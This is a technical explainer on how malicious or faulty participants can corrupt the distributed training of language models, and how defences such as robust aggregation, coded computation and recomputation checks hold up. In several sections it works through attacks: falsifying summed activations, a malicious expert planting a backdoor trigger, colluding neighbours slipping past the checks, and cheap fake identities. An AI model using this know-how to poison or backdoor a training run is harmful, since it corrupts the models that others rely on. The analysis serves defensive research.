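Pipelines and split learning cut a network between layers, so each participant computes whole layers. Tensor parallelism, expert parallelism and sharded training divide individual layers. Lu, Dolatabadi, Ersoy and their colleagues poisoned only pipelines. The attacks described below on the other three methods are deductions from the arithmetic, and the measurements come from faulty hardware and data-parallel training.

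### Why a median cannot protect a sum

Suppose a layer has to compute 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8, where 3 and 1 are weights and 1 and 5 are inputs. Under tensor parallelism, one device computes 3 × 1 = 3, another computes 1 × 5 = 5, and an all-reduce adds the results. Taking their median instead would give 4, which is wrong even though both devices are honest, because 3 and 5 are different terms of one sum. A value between them would be reasonable under data parallelism, where they would be two estimates of the same quantity.

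Adding devices does not help. The parts −40, 3, 5 and 40 also add up to 8, and their median is again 4. The two large parts are not suspicious, because honest parts need not be similar.

If the second device sends −105 instead of 5, the total becomes −102. Data, Song and Diggavi (2019) point out in *Data Encoding for Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization* that a single device can shift such a sum by any amount by adding that amount to its own part. It needs to know the other parts only to force a particular total. Every device receives the same false total, so comparing their copies would not reveal the error.

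A transformer layer usually needs two of these sums in the forward pass, one after attention and one after the feed-forward network, and two more in the backward pass. In a 32-layer model, a malicious device could therefore falsify 128 sums per microbatch, whereas an intermediate pipeline stage sends one activation and one activation gradient. If tensor parallelism covers the whole model, the device also holds part of the first and last layers, which the standard pipeline threat model assumes are held by honest devices.

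Tensor parallelism normally stays inside one machine, whose owner already controls every device and gains nothing from splitting a layer across them. Deliberate attacks that exploit this split would matter mainly if an outsider compromised one processor in the machine, or if faster connections let strangers share a layer. Processors that make accidental errors are a more immediate problem.

### What accidental errors inside a layer do

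Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without signalling an error. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, using 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, using tensor parallelism. Healthy machines produced exactly the same numbers every time, so any difference had to come from a fault.

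The first test measured errors inside a layer by comparing the devices' results after each attention or feed-forward computation, before the devices combined them. It then overwrote the faulty machine's values with the correct ones so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. A second test let errors spread within a training step and measured the resulting error in the weight gradient, relative to the gradient's length. A third let errors accumulate over whole training runs.

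The table compares three of the faulty machines. The last column gives the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning on CosmosQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

| Machine | Wrong numbers in attention outputs (forward pass) | Largest gradient error in a step | Accuracy on CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | None | 90.8% |
| Node 6 | About 2 in a billion | 0.4% | 0% |
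| Node 10 | About 5 in a thousand | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| Node 11 | About 29 in a thousand | 5.1% | 90.6% |

The machine with by far the fewest errors of the three produced the useless model. Its loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, too late to recover. Two other machines had spikes in the middle of the run and still reached 90.3%. An attacker could target the end of fine-tuning, although nobody knows how reliably it could cause a spike.

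Apart from that collapse, the fine-tuned models' outputs differed from those of the healthy machine's model no more than the outputs of a model trained on the same data in a different order did. In pre-training, the loss on every faulty machine stayed almost identical to the healthy machine's, even as the weights drifted away from the healthy machine's weights. One machine made no errors until about step 450, after which its weights began to drift quickly. On most machines, the weights drifted at similar rates despite very different error rates. Ma and colleagues infer that an error mainly moves training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then determines how far the paths diverge.

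As in Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, a normal loss was weak evidence that the weights were unaffected. The results are less useful for estimating how much harm an attacker could do, because the errors were accidental and usually small by the time they reached the gradient, whereas an attacker could push in the same direction at every step. The first test may also understate the error rates, since the constant comparisons slowed the machines and made faults rarer.

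Defences against faulty hardware often assume that a device will not make the same mistake twice. Xia and colleagues have the same device compute queries and keys twice and compare compact fingerprints of the results. A malicious device could falsify both computations in the same way, or just report that they matched. Altenbernd and colleagues repeat the latest training step when an update looks harmful, which works against intermittent faults, but an attacker could falsify the repeated step too.

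Another of Xia and colleagues' checks measures how much each component changes the size of the activation and compares the result with the median across data-parallel replicas. A median makes sense because the replicas hold the same layer. At the chosen threshold, the check caught 41 of 48 large faults and 17 of 48 small ones in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it caught 32 large faults and 7 small ones. An attacker who changed an activation's direction but kept its size normal could avoid this check.

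### How redundant computation can correct a false part

Copies of each part would also allow a majority vote. With at most t malicious workers, 2t + 1 copies guarantee an honest majority, but tolerating 100 malicious workers would require 201 copies. Data et al. reduce this redundancy with an error-correcting code, which stores mixtures of the data instead of whole copies.

They apply it to a simple form of model parallelism called coordinate descent, in which each step updates only some of the weights. The models are generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, whose predictions depend on one weighted sum of the inputs. Let X be the table of training data, with one row per example, and w the list of weights. Without protection, worker i holds a block of columns Xᵢ and the matching weights wᵢ. It sends Xᵢwᵢ to a trusted master, which computes

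Xw = X₁w₁ + … + Xₘwₘ.

The master uses the total and the correct answers to calculate the derivative of the loss, then sends it back so the workers can update their weights. One false part therefore corrupts every worker's update.

The code changes what the workers store. For a small illustration, suppose the master wants two entries of Xw, whose true values are 3 and 5, and one of four workers may be malicious. Before training, the master gives the workers these mixtures of the two rows:

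| Worker | Stored data | Correct reply | Actual reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Row 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Row 1 + row 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 4 | Row 1 + 2 × row 2 | 13 | 13 |

If r₁ to r₄ are the replies, honest workers will always satisfy

r₃ − r₁ − r₂ = 0 and r₄ − r₁ − 2r₂ = 0.

The actual replies give 12 and 0. An error by worker 1 would have made both results non-zero and equal, an error by worker 2 would have made the second twice the first, and an error by worker 4 would have affected only the second. The error must therefore have come from worker 3. The master discards worker 3's reply and recovers 3 and 5 from the others.

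The full method works the same way, with 2t checks. Each worker returns many numbers, so the master first combines them with random coefficients and then needs to search for malicious workers only once. A second encoding protects the weights by having each worker update mixtures of them, from which the master can recover the true weights despite false reports.

With m workers, t of them malicious, the two encodings together take up 2m/(m − 2t) times the original storage. For 1,000 workers, 100 of them malicious, that is 2.5 times the original, compared with 201 times for full copies. If a third of the workers are malicious, it is six times. The storage saving disappears as the malicious share approaches a half. With 50 malicious workers out of 101, the code needs 202 times the original storage, twice as much as full copies. The result is exact for any data as long as fewer than half the workers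 are malicious.

The method does not extend directly to deep networks, for three reasons. First, the code relies on sums, which nonlinear functions generally do not preserve. Suppose a layer replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to 3 and −5, it gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but applied to their sum, −2, it gives 0. The master would therefore have to correct the replies before every nonlinear step, whereas a generalised linear model has only one such step, which the master carries out itself.

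Second, Data and colleagues encode a table that stays the same throughout training, whereas a deep network's weight matrices change at every step. With plain gradient descent, workers might avoid re-encoding the weights by applying an encoded update to the encoded weights. AdamW would prevent this because it divides each weight's update by a different number. Third, the master would have to receive and correct the results of every matrix product, which would be slow over the internet. Randomised checks of matrix products are less demanding, but they only detect errors.

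### What a malicious expert can reach

A mixture-of-experts layer adds up the outputs of a token's chosen experts in proportion to weights pᵢ, which the router sets:

y = x + Σ pᵢEᵢ(x).

The experts' outputs are again different terms of a sum, so a median across them would be meaningless. A small gating weight pᵢ doesn't limit a malicious expert either, because the expert can send an output large enough to compensate.

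A malicious expert directly affects only the tokens routed to it. If a layer has 64 experts, each token uses two, and the router spreads tokens evenly, one expert receives about 3% of them. If the attacker holds one expert in each of 24 such layers and the routing choices are independent, about 53% of tokens pass through at least one malicious expert. Attention then carries the damage to other tokens in the same text. In the backward pass, the expert can also return false activation gradients for its tokens.

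The router can partly learn to avoid a bad expert during training. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to y, then the derivative with respect to pᵢ is gᵀEᵢ(x). This is positive when giving the expert more weight would raise the loss, so the router learns to rely on it less. However, many systems spread tokens across experts to keep all the devices busy, which would push some tokens back to the attacker. The attacker could also behave well most of the time to keep attracting tokens.

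The honest experts adapt too. Suppose two experts have equal weight and their combined contribution should be 2. The honest one outputs 2, but the malicious one outputs −2, so the contribution is 0. Training can correct this by shifting the router's weight towards the honest expert, but also by raising that expert's output. If the weights stayed equal, the honest expert would learn to output 6. Removing the attacker and giving the honest expert all the weight would then produce 6 instead of 2.

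An expert could also be a convenient place for a backdoor. The attacker could observe which tokens the router usually sends to its expert and choose a trigger from among them, so that the expert would be active when the trigger appeared. This would be less reliable early in training, while the router's choices are still changing.

In 2020, Ryabinin and Gusev proposed Learning@home, a system for training experts on volunteers' computers. Long reports that by 2024 it had not been demonstrated beyond 257 million parameters, and that it handled failed machines but not malicious ones. The two problems need different defences because a system can skip an expert that returns no output, but has to check an output to detect that it is wrong.

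### When one worker controls a slice of the gradient

In sharded training, each worker owns a slice of the parameters. It collects the matching slice of every worker's weight gradient, combines these slices and updates its parameters. A robust rule for combining them, such as a median, could protect the owner from false contributions, but a malicious owner can ignore the rule. With 16 workers, that owner could set a sixteenth of the model's parameters to any values, and every worker would then use them.

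Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, address a closely related problem in data-parallel training, where each worker combines a single slice of the gradient to save bandwidth and returns the result. Their protocol checks both the gradients and the workers that combine them:

1. Each worker computes its gradient on a publicly known batch and broadcasts a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each slice. It can no longer change its gradient without being noticed.
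2. The owner of a slice combines the contributions with CenteredClip, a robust average that limits how far any contribution can pull the result. It broadcasts a hash of the result before sending it out.
3. The workers jointly generate a random direction that none of them could have predicted, and use it to test the result.
4. Randomly chosen validators recompute other workers' gradients and test values. If a validator accuses someone, all the workers repeat the calculation and ban whichever party was lying.

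The test in step 3 is easiest to see with an ordinary average. The average of 3 and 5 is 4, and the differences from it, −1 and +1, add up to zero. If the owner claims that the average is 6, the differences are −3 and −1, which add up to −4. A correct CenteredClip result x has a similar property,

Σ (gᵢ − x) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0,

where gᵢ is worker i's slice and τ sets the limit on its influence. Sending all these differences would be expensive, so each worker multiplies its difference by the random direction and broadcasts the single number that results. These numbers should add up to zero. The owner cannot tailor a false result to pass, because it committed to the result before learning the direction. Colluding workers could report false numbers that make the total zero, which is why the validators check those numbers as well.

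Gorbunov and colleagues trained an image classifier with 16 workers, seven of them malicious. With strong clipping and two validators, which used an eighth of the computing power, training recovered from every attack they tried, and the protocol usually removed the attackers within 150 steps. One validator was enough except against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. They also trained the language model ALBERT-large on 64 machines, 31 of them malicious. With four validators, the protocol removed all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss soon returned to its normal course. They ran this larger test only once for each of two attacks.

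In all these experiments, the attackers falsified their own gradients. Mathematical analysis supports the protection against a dishonest slice owner, but the experiments did not test it.

Long writes that Byzantine-tolerant methods of this kind "do not generalize to sharded training". The protocol's design suggests that this is because a validator needs the whole model to recompute a gradient. Under sharding, it would have to fetch most of the weights from other workers, possibly including the one it was checking. A malicious worker could send correct weights to the validator and false ones to everyone else. Broadcasting a hash of each slice of the weights would expose this inconsistency, but wouldn't show that the worker had updated its slice correctly.

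The random-direction test would also need changes. In Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, every worker receives and applies the combined gradient, but in sharded training the owner of a slice normally keeps it and sends out only the updated weights. The owner is also the only worker that stores AdamW's running averages for that slice, so the others cannot check whether the new weights follow from the correct gradient. The owner could publish the gradient and the averages, but this would use more bandwidth, and another worker would still have to check the update.

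## Robust aggregation: where it fails and where it still works

Robust aggregation, the standard defence against malicious workers in data parallelism, needs several estimates of the same quantity. The messages between pipeline stages do not provide these, but the replicas of a stage compute weight gradients for the same layers, so robust aggregation can still be applied to those gradients. It gives weaker protection there than the share of honest workers would imply, because an honest worker that receives a false message contributes a false weight gradient.

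### How one worker can control an average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that averaging gives no protection against even one malicious worker. Suppose n workers send gradients V₁ to Vₙ, and a server combines them with fixed non-zero weights λᵢ:

F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ.

If worker n wants the result to be U, it sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

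If seven of eight equally weighted workers send −1, the eighth can make the average +1 by sending 15. To hit an exact target, an attacker must know what the others sent, and Blanchard and colleagues assume it does. Without that knowledge, an attacker can still dominate the average by sending a huge number.

This result qualifies the claim by Lu and colleagues that pipeline training is more susceptible to poisoning than federated learning. Without a defence, one malicious worker can ruin either. The data-parallel attacker even has more precise control, because it can choose the update to every weight in the model. A pipeline attacker reaches other stages only through their own computations, so it cannot set their weight gradients freely. The pipeline's disadvantage is in defence, because the defender has fewer comparable values from which to recognise a false one.

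### The median, Krum and centred clipping

The simplest robust rule takes the median separately for each weight. If Vᵢⱼ is worker i's gradient for weight j, the combined gradient is

Fⱼ = median(V₁ⱼ, …, Vₙⱼ).

As long as more than half the workers are honest, malicious values cannot push the result outside the range of the honest ones.

Another approach is to select the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding workers can defeat this. One sends a distant value that drags the average away from the honest gradients, and the other sends that average, which the rule then selects. Their own rule, Krum, avoids the problem by ignoring distant gradients. If at most f workers are malicious, the score of worker i is

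s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²,

where the sum covers only the n − f − 2 gradients closest to Vᵢ. Krum selects the gradient with the lowest score.

Centred clipping, which Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol uses, comes from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020). It starts with a guess v, such as the result of the previous training step, and improves it by repeating

v ← v + (1/n) Σ (Vᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖Vᵢ − v‖).

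Each gradient pulls the guess towards itself, but no single pull can exceed τ/n.

Suppose five honest workers send 1, 3, 4, 6 and 6, which average 4, and two colluders send 20 and 100.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 20 |
| Smallest total squared distance to all others | 20 |
| Median | 6 |
| Krum, f = 2 | 4 |
| Centred clipping, τ = 2 | About 5.3 |

The last three results all lie within the honest range. Krum's exact match with the honest average is a coincidence.

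Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, where f of the n workers are malicious, so with eight workers it covers at most two malicious ones. It also requires the honest gradients to agree fairly closely. Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's expected output has a positive inner product with the true gradient g, so that a small step lowers the loss on average. Their proof assumes that the typical distance between an honest gradient and g is less than ‖g‖/η, where η depends on n and f. For n = 8 and f = 2, η ≈ 6.3. If the typical distance were as large as ‖g‖, each worker would have to average over about 40 times as many examples to meet the condition. Language-model training may well fail to meet it, especially late in a run, when the true gradient is small compared with the variation between batches.

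*Fall of Empires* (2019) shows how the median can fail despite an honest majority. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious workers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way. Krum can fail when colluders all send the same small vector pointing against the honest average. Their copies are at zero distance from one another, which lowers their scores, so Krum may select one.

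Both failures depend on honest gradients varying a lot. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* therefore combines centred clipping with worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients over several steps. Averaging smooths out differences between batches, which makes it harder for an attacker to pass off a malicious gradient as normal variation. The combination consistently outperformed the other defences tested. Centred clipping was also accurate without momentum for clipping limits (τ) from 0.1 to 1,000, though a limit larger than every difference between gradients would clip nothing. In an open pipeline, where workers come and go, a new worker would have no past gradients to average.

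### Why the rules do not work between stages

Lu and colleagues argue that defences from federated learning do not transfer to a pipeline. Each stage receives activations from a single predecessor, so it has nothing to compare them with. Extra pipelines would supply comparable values but would need much more computing power. Activations also vary more with the training data than gradients do, so they say a rule based on averages would hurt accuracy. And because workers exchange messages at every stage boundary, a defender would have to apply the rule many times per step.

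The variation in activations is the most fundamental of these obstacles, because more computing power would not remove it. Replicas that process different texts should send different activations. If a defender sent the next stage the median of eight activations, that stage would lose most of the information about all eight texts. This would harm every batch in much the same way as the invisible noise attack, which also discards the information about the text.

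Dolatabadi and colleagues go further and state that aggregation is impossible because activations come from different layers and different batches. This is true of workers in different stages, but the replicas of one stage hold the same layers. The researchers' own defence averages the replicas' activations and tracks that average over time as a reference for judging new messages. In the backward pass, it replaces a suspect activation gradient with an averaged one. The averaged gradient is not correct for the text being processed, but it keeps the pipeline running. The researchers saw no visible harm when only a few workers were affected at a time.

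Aggregation between stages is therefore possible, but its result cannot replace the activation of a particular text. An average taken at a single moment also works badly as a reference for checking messages. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared messages only with the replicas' current average, 77% of the workers they flagged were honest, and the loss reached 6.248. This fits Lu and colleagues' argument that activations vary too much between batches.

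A defender could make activations comparable by giving several replicas the same text. Honest replicas would then return nearly identical values, so a median or majority vote would work. But each extra copy would occupy a worker that could have processed new data.

### Combining weight gradients within a stage

The replicas' weight gradients all estimate the same quantity, so they don't have this problem. A defender can replace the average in each stage's all-reduce with any of the three robust rules. In the earlier example with three weights and eight replicas of each stage, one replica of stage 2 flipped its activation. The table shows what would change if the defender used the median.

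| Stage | Weight gradient from the seven clean pipelines | Weight gradient from the attacked pipeline | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −3 | −1.25 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1.25 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | +3 | −0.5 | −1 |

The median gives the correct update in all three stages, including stage 3, where the outlier comes from an honest worker. It limits the damage without identifying who caused it, and would also limit a single replica's attempt to add a backdoor to the shared weights.

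Applying a rule to each stage separately is a form of layer-wise aggregation. In ordinary data parallelism, a defender can instead treat the gradient of the whole model as one vector. The median gives the same result either way because it handles every weight separately, but Krum may select a different replica in each stage. Krum's guarantee still holds for the whole model if its assumptions hold in every stage, because the inner product for the whole model is the sum of the inner products for the stages, and is positive if each of them is.

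Comparing gradients separately for each stage can make concentrated tampering easier to detect. Suppose a model has 16 stages and honest gradients vary equally in each. Squared distances add up across stages, so honest gradients for the whole model are four times as far apart as those for one stage. A false gradient confined to one stage is therefore four times as large relative to the honest variation when the defender examines that stage alone. But the defender then needs enough honest replicas in every stage.

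Krum also discards a lot of honest work because it keeps only one gradient. With eight replicas, each update uses only an eighth of the data. Blanchard and colleagues suggest repeating the selection to use more of the gradients. Whichever rule the defender chooses, an honest party must apply it, or the workers must be able to check the result, as they do in Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol.

### How false messages use up the honest majority

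Robust rules tolerate a limited number of false gradients, whether or not the senders are honest. In a pipeline, the limit therefore has to cover honest workers that send false gradients because they received false inputs.

Suppose that 5% of the workers in each of 16 stages are malicious and that microbatches take random paths. The share of microbatches that meet at least one malicious worker is

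1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%.

If those workers always falsify their activations, 56% of microbatches produce false weight gradients at every stage. Most of the gradients going into a median would therefore be false, even though 95% of the workers are honest. Trusting the first and last stages lowers the share of false gradients only to 51%.

If untrusted workers can join k stages, half of all paths include a malicious worker when the malicious share of workers at each of those stages reaches 1 − 2^(−1/k).

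| Stages open to strangers | Malicious share at which half of all paths are contaminated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 (as in Pluralis-8B) | 12.9% |
| 14 | 4.8% |
| 30 | 2.3% |

Adding replicas does not change these limits, because they depend only on the malicious share and the number of open stages.

The problem is worse if workers add up the gradients of several microbatches before sharing them. With 14 open stages and only 1% of workers malicious, about 13% of microbatches are contaminated. If each worker combines ten microbatches that took independent paths, roughly three-quarters of the combined gradients include at least one contaminated microbatch. The clean microbatches dilute the contamination, but a large enough false value would still dominate the total. Workers could avoid this by applying the robust rule to microbatches before adding them up, but they would have to store and send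 far more data.

In a fixed grid, an attacker can contaminate only the pipelines in which it controls a worker, so the damage is limited if the malicious workers happen to share a pipeline. But in a grid of eight pipelines with 16 stages each, Krum's guarantee would fail with three malicious workers in different pipelines. Four, about 3% of the 128 workers, would contaminate half of the gradients in every stage.

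An attacker who falsifies only activation gradients does less damage, because they affect only the stages before the attacker's. If 5% of the workers in each of the 14 middle stages were malicious, only the first stage would receive false gradients for more than half of its microbatches.

These figures are calculated assuming independent paths and constant attacks. They show when a robust rule loses its guarantee, which may happen well before training fails. False gradients that point in different directions partly cancel out, and a cautious attacker would tamper with only some messages. The defender can also lower the contaminated share by detecting false activations and discarding the affected microbatches before the replicas combine their gradients.

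### The runs with Krum and Bulyan

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested robust aggregation alongside their monitoring of messages between stages. They replaced all-reduce with Krum or with Bulyan, a related rule that selects several gradients, then averages the values closest to the median for each weight. They used FineWeb to train the Llama-3 model from their main experiments. Three of the eight workers in each attacked stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks.

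| How replicas combined their gradients | Attack | Monitoring | Malicious workers caught | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | No | No | – | 3.840 |
| Average | Yes | Yes | 92.3% | 3.827 |
| Krum | Yes | Yes | 80.6% | 3.873 |
| Bulyan | Yes | Yes | 80.6% | 3.883 |

Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that the robust rules had no significant effect on training and that the two defences complement each other. But under the same attacks, the loss was 0.046 higher with Krum and 0.056 higher with Bulyan than with averaging, or about 5% and 6% higher in perplexity. This effect may be small but real, because the standard deviation of the loss was at most 0.008 in separate tests with five random seeds, although those tests used different attacks and another dataset. The monitoring also caught fewer malicious workers when the replicas used Krum or Bulyan, which the paper does not explain.

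The runs show that the defences can work together, but not that Krum or Bulyan protected the model. The attackers falsified the messages between stages and then took part honestly in the all-reduce, so the runs did not include the attack these rules were designed to stop. The rules may have limited the effect of contaminated gradients that the monitoring missed, but every attacked run with a robust rule also used monitoring, so we cannot separate their effects. A run with Krum and no monitoring would show how well the rule limits the effect of contaminated gradients by itself. A second run that added monitoring and false contributions to the all-reduce would test whether the combination protects against both kinds of attack.

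Three malicious workers out of eight is also more than Krum's guarantee allows, because 2 × 3 + 2 is not less than 8. Krum might still have resisted an attack on the all-reduce in this setting, but Blanchard and colleagues' proof does not cover this case.

### Whether random assignment keeps every stage honest

Robust aggregation needs an honest majority in each stage, and so does Dolatabadi and colleagues' monitoring. An operator who cannot tell which newcomers are malicious can assign them to stages at random. Dolatabadi and colleagues calculate how many malicious workers this can tolerate. With p stages of d replicas each and b malicious workers in total, every stage has fewer than d/2 malicious workers with probability at least 1 − ε if

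b ≤ dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε)).

To derive this, they treat each worker as malicious with probability q = b/(dp). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a random count strays from its average, then bounds the chance that a given stage has d/2 or more malicious workers by

exp(−2d(½ − q)²).

Multiplying by p gives a bound for all the stages together, and setting that bound to ε gives the limit on b. The table applies the formula to 16 stages and a 1% risk of failure.

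| Replicas per stage | Total workers | Malicious workers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | No guarantee (the formula gives −23) |
| 16 | 256 | 5 (2%) |
| 32 | 512 | 82 (16%) |
| 100 | 1,600 | 492 (31%) |

With eight replicas, the size used in most of Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiments, the formula guarantees nothing. This partly reflects how loose Hoeffding's inequality is for small groups, so an exact calculation is more useful. Suppose that 32 of 128 workers are malicious and the operator deals them out at random among 16 stages of eight. The probability that no stage receives more than three is

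[x³²] (1 + 8x + 28x² + 56x³)¹⁶ / C(128, 32).

The numbers 1, 8, 28 and 56 are how many ways there are to place zero, one, two or three malicious workers among a stage's eight positions. [x³²] is the coefficient of x³² in the expanded expression, and C(128, 32) is the number of ways to choose 32 positions out of 128. The result is about 9%, so there is a 91% chance that at least one stage lacks an honest majority. The chance that at least one stage has a malicious majority, meaning five or more of its eight workers, is about 33%.

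Krum would do even worse, because it tolerates only two malicious workers in a stage of eight. Every stage would stay within that limit only if each received exactly two of the 32 malicious workers, which has a probability of about one in ten million.

The chance of losing an honest majority stays below 1% only if at most eight of the 128 workers, or about 6%, are malicious. That 1% covers a single random assignment. If the operator reshuffled all the workers 100 times during a run, the chance of at least one failure would be almost half. Real runs replace a few workers at a time, so the risk would build up more slowly.

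Dolatabadi and colleagues did not test this risk, because they fixed the number of malicious workers in each attacked stage at two or three out of eight. If they had assigned the same overall share of malicious workers at random, at least one stage would usually have violated their assumption.

Large stages can preserve an honest majority, but they don't keep malicious workers off the paths through the model. With 100 replicas in each of 16 stages, random assignment can keep an honest majority in every stage even if 31% of all workers are malicious. But at that share, more than 99% of random paths through 14 open stages would include at least one malicious worker.

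### Fake identities

These limits apply to workers rather than people, and one person can register many workers under different names. This is called a Sybil attack, and it can let a small minority of people control a majority of the workers whose gradients a robust rule compares.

The cost could be low. Suppose a pipeline has 14 open stages with eight honest workers in each, 112 in total. An attacker who added six machines, spread across the stages, would contaminate more than half of the paths. At the $1.25 an hour that Cruz gives for a processor able to hold one stage, the six machines would cost $7.50 an hour. Matching the number of honest workers in every stage would take 112 machines and cost $140 an hour. Matching it in one stage would take only eight machines, if the attacker could get them all assigned there.

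An admission test that checks each newcomer's hardware makes fake identities more expensive, because each must appear to have a working processor. It cannot stop someone who rents real machines. It also might not stop someone who uses one machine to pass the test several times, since a worker that sends constant values needs almost no computing power after admission. The operator could make this reuse harder by testing all workers at once and repeating the tests at unpredictable times.

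Another option is to give each person one vote, instead of each machine. Within each stage, the operator could combine the gradients from each person's machines before applying the robust rule. Some participants in Pluralis-8B ran more than one machine, so the difference could be substantial. But an attacker could create an account for each machine, and to prevent this the operator would need to require proof of identity or a deposit, either of which would make the run less open.

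The gradients might reveal some fake identities. Honest replicas train on different data, so they should not send identical gradients, and a group of exact copies would be suspicious. Attackers could add a little noise to each copy, but more noise would make them benefit less from Krum's rule, which selects gradients that lie close to others.

The operator can also run some replicas of every stage itself and limit the number of replicas per stage. However many identities an attacker registers, it can then take only the places left for outsiders. But outsiders may hold most of the places in a stage, as they did in one stage of Pluralis-8B. To guarantee an honest majority regardless of how many identities the attacker creates, the operator would have to run more than half of each stage's replicas itself.

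## Recomputing and verifying a participant's work

Robust aggregation compares workers with one another, so it needs several honest replicas of every stage. Recomputation repeats a worker's calculation elsewhere and compares the results, which can expose a false message even in a single pipeline. Repeating everything roughly doubles the work of training. Verifiers can do less work by checking a random sample, repeating only disputed calculations, or requiring the worker to provide a mathematical proof that the result is correct.

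### How a stage checks its predecessor

Lu and colleagues give each stage a copy of the layers held by the stage before it. In the forward pass, stage s makes two checks on stage s − 1:

1. Stage s − 1 sends its output together with the input it claims to have used. Stage s runs that input through its copy and checks that it gets the same output.
2. Stage s − 2 also sends its output directly to stage s, over a "jumping connection". Stage s checks that this matches the input that stage s − 1 claimed.

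In the earlier example with three weights of 1, suppose stage 2 receives 1 and sends −1. Stage 3 runs 1 through its copy of stage 2, gets 1, and raises an alarm. Stage 2 could claim its input was −1, and the copy would then also return −1. But stage 3 has received 1 directly from stage 1, so the claim fails the second check.

An alarm from stage s means that stage s − 1 sent false values, stage s is lying about the result, or stage s − 2 sent different values to stages s − 1 and s. Lu and colleagues rule out the last case by routing all messages through a trusted server. Each stage submits its output once, and the server forwards it to the next two stages, so only stages s − 1 and s remain suspects.

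The server then bypasses both suspects by sending the output of stage s − 2 to stage s + 1. Training continues without a restart, but stage s − 2 must also leave its weights unchanged for that step because the copy of its layers is on a bypassed machine. In a six-stage pipeline, one alarm can therefore stop weight updates in half the model for one batch.

A malicious stage could exploit this by raising false alarms at every step. The server would keep bypassing both it and its innocent predecessor without identifying which was at fault. The operator could identify the culprit by giving both workers new neighbours, since only the culprit of the two should be suspected again.

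Lu and colleagues describe the checks for the forward pass and say that the backward pass mirrors them. Mirroring them exactly would require each stage to hold a copy of its successor as well as its predecessor, but stage s could probably reuse its copy of stage s − 1. It knows the input to stage s − 1 and computes the activation gradient that stage s − 1 receives, so it can calculate what stage s − 1 should send back.

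### What the experiments tested

The table gives the perplexity of four fine-tuned models when the attacker flipped the signs of activations.

| Model | arXiv: no attack | arXiv: attacked | arXiv: attacked, with defence | OpenWebText: no attack | OpenWebText: attacked | OpenWebText: attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 22.61 | 601.92 | 19.31 | 41.38 | 3,563.56 | 34.85 |
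| BLOOM-560M | 67.15 | 1,682.94 | 22.54 | 122.25 | 3,984.84 | 61.65 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | 35.34 | 185.11 | 19.12 | 53.41 | 2,435.17 | 36.56 |
| BLOOM-7B | 59.06 | 818.43 | 27.91 | 102.94 | 3,077.24 | 52.62 |

The defended model did better than the unattacked one in all eight comparisons. Lu and colleagues suggest that bypassing stages reduced overfitting, much as stochastic depth does by randomly omitting layers during training. This is plausible, but it means the unattacked models are again a poor baseline. An unattacked run with random bypasses would have shown how much of the improvement came from bypassing alone.

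At most points in training, the defence also reached a lower training loss than restarting each attacked step. This is expected, because restarting uses up a step without training the model.

These results show that fine-tuning can tolerate frequent bypasses. They provide less evidence about detection, which Lu and colleagues did not test separately because they considered it logically proven. Bypassing may work less well when training from scratch, because a published model's layers are already useful when some neighbouring layers are missing.

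### Whether detection is certain

Lu and colleagues claim to detect malicious behaviour with 100% probability. Their argument works if only one stage is malicious, which is the case they test, and if honest machines always compute the same numbers.

Two malicious neighbours can defeat this check. Suppose stage s − 1 sends a false activation and stage s, the only stage that checks it, does not report it. If stage s then processes the false activation correctly, stage s + 1 finds that stage s's input and output match and has no reason to raise an alarm, so the false value continues through the pipeline.

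Attackers could end up next to each other by chance. In a six-stage pipeline with trusted ends, two attackers placed at random in the four middle stages would be neighbours half the time. With 14 middle stages, two attackers would be neighbours 14% of the time, and at least two of three attackers would be neighbours about 40% of the time. If each stage had copies of its two predecessors, three consecutive stages would have to collude, but this would require another round of recomputation.

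The second problem is that computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In 16-bit arithmetic, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, because 2049 can't be represented and rounds to 2048, but 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. Different processors split up large sums differently, and Lu and colleagues used four types of processor in their experiments. Honest workers would probably fail an exact comparison between two types. A tolerance would prevent this, but would also let an attacker make changes smaller than the tolerance.

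A stage and its copy must hold the same weights throughout training, but if they run on different processors, rounding differences make their updates differ slightly and their weights drift apart. AdamW can magnify the drift because it rescales each weight's gradient, so a rounding difference may noticeably change an update when the gradient is close to zero. The operator could refresh the copies regularly, but would need to know that the weights used for the refresh were correct.

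### What full duplication costs

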